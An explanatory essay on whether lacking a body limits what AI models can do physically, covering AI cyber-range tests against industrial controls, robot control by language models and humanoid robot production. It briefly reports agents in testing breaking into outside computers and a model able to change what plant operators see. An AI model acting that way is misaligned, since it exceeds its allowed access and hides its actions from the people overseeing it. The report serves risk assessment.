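AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model failed on Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the office part of the range, so the failure provides little evidence about its ability to operate industrial controls. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in three of ten attempts. This shows that success is possible, but the results are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

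Both older ranges were easy targets because the models began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder. It built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, gave it stronger protections and planted no route for an attacker to find. Building it took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.4 hours and $168.

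Even so, Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It had automatic protection software but no security team, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows defences. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an error in the set-up also put the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without any login details. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a larger budget could improve them.

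Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Small water companies and factories without a security team would be among the easier targets.

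An attack on an office network can also have physical effects without reaching the controls. In 2021, criminals infected the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and filling stations ran out of fuel.

### A test on real equipment

The equipment in all of AISI's ranges was simulated, but the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton used real industrial controllers, a motor and a robot arm, set up like a small factory in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), leading AI models achieved all eight goals the firm set. In one run, a model went from the outer edge of the network to the control system in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took control of it and moved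 it. Another got into the software that supervises the plant, from which it could have sent commands to 14 devices and changed what operators saw on their screens, possibly keeping them from noticing that anything was wrong.

InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report, says that a person had to approve each dangerous step in Booz Allen's tests, including exploiting a weakness and moving equipment, and that the findings are preliminary. Booz Allen did not name the two models it tested, and it sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Some of the defences worked. One controller did not accept a stop command at first, and a motor set to local control did not start when a model tried to start it remotely. The models often found another way, but no security team was trying to stop them.

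The clearest evidence that remote attackers can do physical damage comes from attacks by people. Help Net Security reports that over about six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. In a separate case, an attacker targeting Mexican government organisations used AI, mostly Claude, which identified a water utility's management system as a possible route to the utility's controls, but there was no evidence that the attacker reached them.

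Planning an attack is also easier than carrying one out. The security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against water and power systems, and Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans about nine times in ten. The plans used information that Frenos supplied, and some left out critical steps or assumed access that the model did not have. The best open-weight model succeeded 36.2 per cent of the time. Open models' weaker performance offers some protection for now, because nobody can restrict copies of them. That protection may not last, since Haigh expects open models with hacking skills like GPT-6 Astra's to appear during 2027.

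### Permission or a break-in?

Hacking into equipment is the more obvious danger, but it is better suited to causing damage than to making anything. Someone who takes over a bottling plant can stop it in minutes. Using it to bottle something else would take new ingredients, deliveries, cleaning and repairs, and the staff would have to cooperate for weeks. Even GPT-5, which had the cooperation of all of Ginkgo's staff, needed them to fix stock solutions and buy ingredients. An intruder could damage equipment without this help, because a single failure in the right place may be enough.

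Industrial sites have protections that are separate from their networks. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the software is doing. Staff can often switch equipment to manual control. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand. Manual control limits the harm from an attack on one utility. It would help less against attacks on many utilities at once, because each has a limited number of crews, and it doesn't help when the equipment is wrecked.

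Some sites also keep their control systems off the internet. This is a good defence against an agent with no helpers on site, but it depends on people not carrying malware in. The Stuxnet worm wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2009, although the plant was not connected to the internet. Someone probably brought the worm in on a USB stick. Skilled teams, widely believed to be American and Israeli, built Stuxnet, and they knew exactly which equipment they were attacking.

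A model with the owner's permission faces few of these obstacles, because the owner opens the connection, stocks and repairs the machines, and pays for the electricity. Owners have good reasons to do this. JPL, for example, expects to save planning time. SynBioBeta quotes a founder of Ginkgo who expects more experiments to move to automated laboratories. As this happens, people are likely to approve fewer of the commands, because waiting for a person to sign off on each one soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Companies will probably first stop requiring approval where a mistake does little harm, such as spoiling a plate of samples. Competition may then push them to drop more important approvals.

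Permission is therefore the more plausible route to large and lasting physical effects, including any that require production. A break-in is more plausible as a cause of sudden damage, and for the next few years the most likely culprit is a person using a model as a tool. Permission and break-ins can overlap, as when agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside computers. A model that a factory had connected to its controls could do something the factory's owner never wanted without breaking in. It might also make a mistake, and if a thousand factories used the same model, the same mistake could happen at all of them on the same day.

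The owner can easily withdraw the model's permission on the first day, but this may be much harder after five years if the operators who knew how to run the equipment have left and nobody has replaced them. The damage the model can do then depends heavily on what the interface allows. A model that can only choose a temperature between 15 and 25 degrees can spoil some seedlings, while one that can rewrite the controller's program can make the boiler do anything it is physically capable of.

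Most equipment also does only one job. Ginkgo's robots can mix and measure liquids in thousands of combinations, but they cannot replace a broken pump, and Perseverance cannot repair its own wheels. A model connected to every automated machine in a city could disrupt much of what happens there, but it would still need a person, or a much more versatile machine, to carry a new pump down a flight of stairs and install it.

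## Can a language model control a robot body?

To carry a pump downstairs and install it, a machine would need arms, hands, a way to move around and something to control them. Humanoid robots have the first three, at least roughly. Some people doubt that a language model could control such a robot, because it has learned about the world from text and pictures and has never touched anything.

### Does understanding take a body?

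A language model might not understand the word "slippery" and still be able to control a robot holding a wet glass. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether words for physical things get their meaning from sensation and movement. If they do, a language model, which has had neither, can use "slippery" without knowing what it means. But concluding that the model would drop the glass also requires assuming that a system without the experience lacks the skill, and researchers can test that assumption by giving a model a robot to control.

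In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to expect machines' physical skills to lag behind their reasoning. He observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract reasoning for only a very short time. In his view, the skills evolution has refined longest are the hardest to reproduce, even if they feel effortless to us.

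The prediction has held up well. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in 2023, when no robot on sale could clear a dinner table. The explanation is shakier, because robots now walk far better than they handle things, even though legs evolved long before hands. Timothy B. Lee similarly says in his 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*) that dancing turned out to be fairly easy for robots, while picking something up without crushing it is hard because it takes exactly the right amount of force.

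Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models are not a route to human-level intelligence at all. He has made the case in many talks and in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Acting sensibly in the physical world requires a model of what will happen if you do one thing rather than another.
2. Text carries too little information to learn such a model from.
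3. A system that produces one word at a time cannot reason its way round the gap, because small errors accumulate.

To support the second premise, LeCun estimates that a child's eyes send about two megabytes of data to the brain each second. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, so she has taken in about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large model. This is good evidence that sight supplies a great deal of data, but weaker evidence that text supplies too little, since much of what the eyes take in barely changes from one second to the next. The leading models also learn from images now.

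The third premise has become less plausible. If every word had a 1 per cent chance of ruining an answer, a 500-word answer would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Models now write working programs much longer than that, because they can detect and correct their mistakes. LeCun's first premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't count against a model that learns from video and from moving a robot.

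### The missing sense of touch

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, made a narrower argument that is harder to answer. Brooks has built robots since the 1970s, and his companies' products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He reasons that:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people had already found ways to record each of them that keep what a human needs to understand it.
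2. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, and companies such as Figure and Tesla are training their humanoids mainly on video.
4. So these humanoids will not learn to be dexterous.

The second premise has good support. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with some 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In the first, this takes her seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. She still lights the match, so losing feeling in her fingertips made the task harder but not impossible. A robot may be worse off than she was, because she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice with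 working fingertips.

The success of language models is some evidence against the first premise. Brooks admits that nearly everyone expected language to need grounding in experience of the world, and that he was astonished when the models succeeded without it. One of his readers suggested that robots might learn to use their hands from enough video, as models learned language from text, but added that the internet has no comparable stock of data on dexterity.

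Brooks's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He argues against training with ordinary cameras alone, and he praises academic work that also records touch. He expects plenty of robots called humanoids within fifteen years, many with wheels instead of feet and simple two-fingered grippers instead of hands. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money, so he has a financial interest in the debate, as do the companies he criticises.

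### From pictures to movements

A vision-language-action model produces movements much as a language model produces text. Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a cup in the sink.

1. Cameras photograph the table, and software turns the pictures, the instruction and the current angles of the joints into numbers.
2. The model computes a short sequence of movements, such as the joint angles for each of the next 50 steps.
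3. A controller drives the motors towards each set of angles in turn, making small corrections far more often than the model could.
4. After some or all of the steps, the cameras take new pictures and the model computes another sequence, so the arm can adjust if the cup has moved.

A 50-step sequence lasts between one and two seconds at 30 to 50 steps a second. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, then train it on robot movements. The model can therefore recognize a cup before it is trained to pick one up.

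Many robots have a slower language model above this one, which breaks "clear the table" into smaller instructions such as "pick up the cup". *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Figure and Google DeepMind both use this arrangement. Figure's planning model had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot, so it could respond faster.

The slower model can also review individual movements. The Galbot team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) paired OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. π0.5 proposed 50 steps at a time, and Astra either approved up to the first 15 or replaced them with a correction of up to five steps. On ten simulated two-armed tasks, π0.5 supplied 85.6 per cent of the steps the robot carried out. The pair succeeded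 in 48 per cent of attempts, compared with 26 per cent for Astra alone.

### Forty seconds is too long to fall over

A language model running in a distant data centre can plan a task for a robot but is much too slow to keep it balanced. A humanoid can be modelled as a weight on top of a one-metre pole. Once it starts to tip, the lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds, so a lean of one degree becomes 45 degrees in a little over a second. The robot recovers by pushing against the ground, which according to Brooks happens over a few hundred milliseconds. Sending a signal to the data centre and back might take only a tenth of a second, but the model also needs time to produce an answer.

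When the Galbot team had Astra direct a simulated walking robot, each answer took 39.86 seconds on average. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 answers, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes of waiting, during which the simulation was paused. A real robot that lost its balance would fall long before the first answer arrived. Even with the pauses, Astra did not finish the obstacle course in any of five attempts.

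Falls also endanger bystanders. Brooks calculates that a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs eight times the energy to keep itself upright, and he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size robot when it is walking.

A language model doesn't need to keep a robot balanced if the robot's own software does. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests with a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Astra set the direction and speed, and the manufacturer's software moved the legs. The robot turned, walked to its target and stopped in all three trials. In a separate test at a table, it picked up and dropped an object in two trials out of three. But Astra spent about 90 per cent of each run working out what to do, and a single trial at the table took more than an hour.

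Slow decisions can also spoil tasks that don't require balance. The joint team built a simulated flat where time kept passing while Astra thought. Astra watched an egg fry and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but about 90 seconds passed before the burner was off, and by then the egg had charred.

Faster chips and smaller models would help with eggs, and perhaps eventually with walking. For now, a language model in a data centre can direct a robot as long as a controller closer to the motors handles everything urgent, because the model's instructions arrive with a delay.

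### Puppeteers, films and simulators

Robot models learn a lot from teleoperation, in which a person controls the real robot by moving a second copy of it by hand or by wearing a virtual-reality headset. The person repeats a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and the model learns to imitate the recordings. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, says these recordings are limited because operators get little sense of the forces involved and can do little more with the robot's fingers than open and close them. They can also place things only to within about one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding a towel.

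Recording data this way is slow. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post by a robotics researcher, partly attributes the continuing success of π0.5 to its tens of thousands of hours of good robot data. That is more time than the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake. The child is still much better with her hands, so either she learns more from each hour or the recordings lack something she gets, such as touch.

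Video is much cheaper to collect. Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick up objects. Video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, a limitation Brooks criticizes.

In simulation, a robot can fall a million times without breaking anything, and training this way has worked well for walking. Simulators are less reliable for things that bend, stick or slip. The joint team notes that simulation has predicted real results for short tabletop tasks but not yet for long household jobs.

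A general-purpose model may not need robot training for every new task. On four simulated humanoid tasks, Astra succeeded 70.8 per cent of the time with no demonstrations. Its success rate rose to 90.8 per cent after it studied recordings of the tasks and wrote itself notes, with no change to its weights. This doesn't prove that text is enough, because Astra's original training may have included plenty of robot data. But it is evidence against the idea that a model needs long experience in a particular body to control it.

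### Passing the butter

Butter-Bench, by Andon Labs, deliberately doesn't test dexterity. Sharrock and colleagues put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms. The models could choose simple commands such as driving forward, turning, taking a photograph, going to a point on a map or sending a message. The robot had to find packages by the door, work out which one held butter, take it to somebody and wait until they had picked it up. Each model tried six tasks, five times each.

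The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40 per cent of its runs. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 37 per cent and GPT-5 in 30 per cent. Three people who operated the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building in advance, averaged 95 per cent. In one task, the person who wanted the butter had moved, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. Every model failed this task in all five runs. Another task required the robot to wait for confirmation, but Grok 4 left for its charger six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived.

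Some of the scores overstate the models' ability. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60 per cent on planning a multi-stage route, but Sharrock and colleagues thought this was luck, because models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls and the robot sometimes drifted round the corner by accident. Some differences between models are also too small to mean much. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which has special training for robots, succeeded in 8 of 30 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

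All of these models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The human result should stay relevant for longer. People using the same wheels and camera did nearly everything the tasks required, so the models failed because of poor judgement and a poor grasp of space.

### Fetching a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested a different skill, getting an unfamiliar robot to work. Two teams of four Anthropic employees with little experience of robots each had a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks that both finished. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude gave up too early on the easiest way to connect and eventually needed a hint from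 the organisers.

Claude didn't prevent every mistake. Its team told the robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

Two teams on one day are a very small sample, and people who use Claude every day may do unusually badly without it. The follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), is more informative because Claude Opus 4.7 did the job alone, with a researcher only to plug in the laptop and approve its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181 minutes, and Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks on its own and got stuck at connecting to the robot.

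Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but didn't control it well enough to bring it back. People had managed this with a handheld controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that also managed it. The manufacturer's software controlled the robot's legs throughout, so the experiment isn't evidence that Claude could teach a robot to walk.

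### Unfamiliar objects and rooms

Robot companies' videos are poor evidence of how well their robots would work in an unfamiliar kitchen. A video shows that a robot did something once, but rarely how many attempts it took. A robot that succeeds one time in ten has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The companies also choose the room, and Brooks points out that the homes in Figure's training videos are much tidier than ordinary people's homes.

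Leaderboards are better but have their own problems. On RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of robot models, and some teams took part without finishing the evaluations assigned to them. Another leaderboard, RoboLab, has all its tests run by Nvidia staff. It is harder to game, but Nvidia's own model was at the top. According to the blog post on leaderboards, no model clearly leads across all of them. Tests on physical robots give the most direct evidence, but *X2Real* (2026) notes that they are small because laboratories have few robots, and hard to repeat because laboratories differ.

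How much a robot model's performance drops in a new setting depends on what has changed. Earlier studies, summarised in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), found that models perform better with new lighting or backgrounds than with a moved camera or a different starting position. *WLA³* (2026) reports that a new model succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time on six real tasks with changed object positions, lighting and backgrounds, 15.7 percentage points more than the model π0.5. However, both models had trained on demonstrations of the same six tasks, and the new model's developers ran the test. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) gives trial-by-trial results for an older and simpler method called ACT, whose success rate fell from 18 per cent in familiar conditions to 8 per cent in unfamiliar ones, though both figures are based on only a few successes.

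RoboLab is a stricter test because it provides no demonstrations of its tasks. *RoboLab* (2026) reported low success rates for general-purpose robot models in simulation, and most models did worse as the table became more cluttered. On ten RoboLab tasks, the Galbot team found that π0.5 succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts and Astra, working alone, in 49. Most of these were simple pick-and-place tasks. The joint team also tried Astra on RoboLab and called its success moderate, so Astra's 98 per cent in the Galbot test is probably due in part to the choice of tasks. The comparison may also understate what specialised models can do, since Physical Intelligence has already described a successor to π0.5 in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026).

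The joint team's tests on eight real robots are the best evidence so far of what a leading language model can do with a body. Astra received no demonstrations, only notes written by people about each robot and sometimes about the task. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials and finished folding cloth in two of four. It succeeded in 9 of 23 trials on a wheeled robot that had to navigate and search for objects. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, across three robots. With so few attempts, its true success rate at inserting plugs could still be as high as about 25 per cent, but even that would be too low for reliable work.

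These results partly support the sceptics. The model did badly at handling things that bend and at tasks that depend on feeling a part slide into place, which is where Brooks would expect touch to matter most. But it moved blocks and bowls almost without error despite never having had a body, which is hard to reconcile with the view that physical competence requires bodily experience.

Astra was even less dependable when nobody had laid out the task. In the simulated flat, it put the milk in the refrigerator and then left the door open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed. The joint team chose these episodes to illustrate failures, so the episodes don't show how often such failures happen.

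### Bad bodies or bad brains?

Humanoid robots are not very useful yet. In her debate with Lee, Cotra leans towards blaming bad brains rather than bad bodies, and she thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. Lee gives more weight to bodies. He thinks today's robot hands are nowhere near as good as human ones, and he worries about durability and the cost of repairs.

One way to find out is to keep the robot's body the same and change its controller. If the robot then performs much better, the body was not what limited it.

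| Body | Weaker control | Stronger control |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, ten RoboLab tasks | π0.5: 36% | GPT-6 Astra: 98% |
| Simulated dexterous hands, ten tasks (average score out of 100) | Astra alone: 16.6 | Astra and π0.5 together: 61.6 |
| Wheeled robot in Butter-Bench | Best language model: 40% | People: 95% |
| Robot dog with a beach ball | Claude Opus 4.7's program: not fetched | Person with a controller: fetched |
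| Real dexterous hands, grasping a toy or bottle | Astra alone: 0 of 3 | Astra with grasps scripted by people: 3 of 3 |

The table supports Cotra's view, though some rows are weaker evidence than others. Driving a wheeled robot with no arms requires little of its hardware, and three trials are very few. The simulated hands never wear out or overheat, and π0.5 had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task. Even so, better control produced large gains with each of these bodies.

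Physical robots had problems that simulations leave out. On one robot, the finger joints stalled under load during repeated grasps, and the hand reached 62°C, the limit Astra had set. On another, an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. Arms shut down when they pressed too hard on a table, and Astra couldn't restart them. In simulation, Astra often succeeded by retrying many times, but this is a poor strategy on a machine that heats up with each attempt.

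Some failures were due to both the body and the controller. Astra could not put a flower in a vase with a single arm, because the gripper's camera had no view of the mouth of the vase. With a two-armed robot, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera had a clear view, and then succeeded. The second arm helped, but success also depended on the controller using that arm to get a better view. People who teleoperate robots rarely do this, since they can see the table directly, so a model trained only on their recordings would have little chance to learn it.

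Problems with touch are harder to attribute to the body or the brain alone. A hand without good sensors is a flaw in the body, but it also produces poor training data, which makes the brain worse. A better brain might compensate by watching closely, as the woman with numb fingertips presumably did. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tests touch, among other abilities, in GPT-6, so researchers have at least begun to find out whether a language model can use touch readings.

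Cotra's answer would look wrong if skilled people using good controls to operate today's robot hands failed at the same jobs as the models. The controls would have to convey a sense of force, because otherwise they, rather than the hands, might have caused the failure. Her answer would also look wrong if models kept improving but their results with real hands did not. Cotra wants to know whether $100 million would buy a great robot hand, and if not, why not.

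Holson proposes tasks for a robot Olympics, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out and fastening a button. The argument that today's robot bodies are inadequate would weaken if a better model got existing hands to do such tasks without new sensors. Brooks would be clearly wrong if the robot had learned these and many similar tasks from video alone. Lee points out that people could also redesign machines with bigger knobs, so poor hands may matter less than they seem to.

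Cotra is probably right that control was the main obstacle to robots lifting, carrying and sorting solid objects. That obstacle became much smaller in 2026, though speed is still a serious problem. For fine work, the question is still open, because nobody has run the test that would settle it, with human operators controlling the robot and getting good force feedback. A robot installing a pump would have to line up bolts and seat a seal, which is more like inserting a plug than stacking bowls.

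## Does the growth of humanoid robot manufacturing change the answer?

Companies shipped more humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. If language models are harmless because they lack bodies, that protection will shrink as general-purpose robots become common. Even someone who finds the embodiment objection convincing today should expect it to fail eventually.

The argument holds only if there are enough robots to matter and those same robots can already do useful work and be commanded by a model. A million robots that can only perform dance routines would be of little help to a model, as would a million skilled robots that take orders only from a person standing beside them.

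### How many robots are there?

The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, as TechNode reported. AgiBot, based in Shanghai, shipped 5,168 of them, and Unitree, based in Hangzhou, shipped 4,200. Smart Analytics Global counted roughly 19,100 in the first six months of 2026, more than 97 per cent of them from Chinese makers, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 over the same six months. It counted over 16,000 more from July to September, bringing its nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

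Smart Analytics Global expects companies to ship about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 a year by 2030. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) similarly forecasts more than 510,000 for 2030. Getting from 60,000 to 500,000 in four years takes growth of about 70 per cent a year, much slower than in 2026. On that path, companies would ship about 1.1 million humanoids from 2026 to 2030, though some of the early ones would have worn out by the end of that period.

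Analysts have underestimated the industry's growth before. In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* forecast 38,000 shipments a year by 2030. The industry passed that number in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint.

Manufacturers, by contrast, have tended to predict too many robots. Elon Musk predicted in January 2025 that Tesla would build several thousand of its Optimus robots that year. Chan's *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (2026) reports Omdia's estimate that Tesla shipped a few hundred at most. Counterpoint's estimate of Tesla's market share implies about 800. AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped about 14,300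 humanoids in the first nine months. Unless AgiBot's target includes other kinds of robot, it would have to ship at least 25,000 more in the last three months to meet it.

### Why the counts differ

Even for 2025, a completed year, estimates range from 13,000 humanoid robots (Omdia) to 18,000 (IDC), according to CGTN (2026). Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a humanoid.

Sales figures for humanoid robots depend heavily on which robots are counted. The Shenzhen company UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, but only 921 of them were full-size, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Counterpoint gave UBTECH 4.4 per cent of the market, or about 970 robots, so it evidently left out nearly all the smaller ones. If it had included them, Counterpoint's world total would have been about 37,000 instead of 22,000, and UBTECH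 would have ranked first instead of fourth. Similarly, about 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 robots that IDC credited to AgiBot in 2025 were full-size. Some counts also include robots with wheels instead of legs.

Cheap consumer robots could soon make the totals even harder to interpret. PrimeBOT, a Chinese company that sells home robots from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), announced its 10,000th robot in November 2026, according to the Global Times. It had made half of them in the previous two weeks. At that pace, it would make about 130,000 a year, more than twice Smart Analytics Global's 2026 forecast for the whole industry. This may explain why China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, as the same article reports.

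Analysts also count robots at different stages between the factory and the customer. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 446,000 humanoids a year by 2030, but the forecast covers only sales to outsiders, leaving out prototypes, trials and robots that a company keeps for itself, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). A model could command a robot kept in its maker's factory as easily as any other, even though the forecast excludes it. Analysts' counts can also differ from companies' own. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, about 1,300 more than Omdia counted.

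The most useful number for this argument would be how many robots large enough for physical work are in operation. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* estimates that 7,000 to 8,000 commercial humanoids were operating worldwide in mid-2026, but it does not identify the surveys behind this figure, so it is only a rough guide. If it is about right, only about a quarter of the 32,000 humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 were at work commercially, and most of the rest were probably in laboratories, training centres or storage.

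### The new factories

On 12 September 2026, UBTECH began production in Liuzhou, in southern China, at what it calls the world's first factory designed to make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year. The line is meant to finish one every ten minutes. At that pace, UBTECH could make 10,000 robots in 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour days, without a night shift. But Diario TI's *Con tecnología de Siemens, UBTECH inaugura una fábrica* notes that ten minutes is the designed pace and that UBTECH has published no figures for finished robots. Finding buyers may be harder, since UBTECH would need to sell full-size robots at more than five times its early 2026 rate to keep the line busy.

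UBTECH's wheeled Cruzr robots unload pallets at the plant, pick up components and carry them between workstations. The company describes the plant as robots building robots, but specialised machines, robot arms and human workers still do most of the precise assembly, as Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* explains. A humanoid has more than 2,000 screws of about 50 kinds, according to Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm*, and dedicated stations control the depth and tightness of each one. The Cruzr robots do useful warehouse work, but the factory could not run without its human staff.

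The carmaker Xpeng plans to start large-scale production of a humanoid called Iron in January 2027, on a line that can assemble one every 150 seconds, according to TechCentral.ie. It hopes to sell tens of thousands that year. Running eight hours a day, the line could make 30,000 in about 156 days, so here too demand is more likely to be the limit than assembly speed. The first Irons will work as sales assistants in Xpeng's own shops.

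Tesla has started making its humanoid robot, Optimus, in Fremont, California. Its third-quarter report, published on 21 October 2026, calls the robots "the first production-quality bots that we have manufactured", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. According to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026), the report lists Fremont as starting to ramp up production and a second factory, in Texas, as under construction, but doesn't give a price or the number of robots built.

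Musk wants to reach 20,000 robots a week, or just over a million a year. That is about twice what Smart Analytics Global expects from every company in the world in 2030. He told investors it would take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer", according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance*. His forecast for 2025 is a reason to doubt that timeline. Tesla also has to make many of the parts itself or find companies willing to start making them, because no supply chain for them existed. This will probably slow production in the early years but matter less later, since suppliers can keep using the production lines they build.

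Prices are already low enough for many businesses. Chan reports that some Chinese humanoids cost less than $6,000 and that a full-size one from the startup Matrix Robotics costs about $99,000. Morgan Stanley put the average price at $46,000 in 2025. UBTECH's revenue from full-size robots in early 2026, which includes services, works out at about $96,000 per robot sold. The company aims to make each one for less than $20,000 by 2030. A language model with money to spend would still do better to hire people for most errands. The $46,000 average price of a humanoid would pay for 1,840 jobs at $25 each, the median price on RentAHuman.

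### What are the robots for?

Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint rank the same five companies in the same order for early 2026, but they give very different accounts of what customers do with the robots.

| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Robots shipped | About 19,100 | Over 22,000 |
| Largest group of uses | Industrial and commercial: over 70% | Entertainment, data production and research: over 60% |
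| Service and guidance | Probably within the 70% | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | Within the 70% | 13% |
| Warehouses and logistics | Within the 70% | 5% |
| Trend | Up from about 50% a year earlier | Entertainment, data and research down slightly |

Both could be right if they mean different things by "commercial". A company that rents out a robot to dance at the opening of a shopping centre is using it commercially, but Counterpoint would count that robot under entertainment. Counterpoint says performance rentals are a major use of AgiBot's smaller models. Its figures for service, manufacturing and logistics total 37 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, more than half of the robots it lists under entertainment, data and research would also have to count as commercial. That is possible, but it is a large share, so the two firms probably disagree about some facts as well as about how to classify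 the robots.

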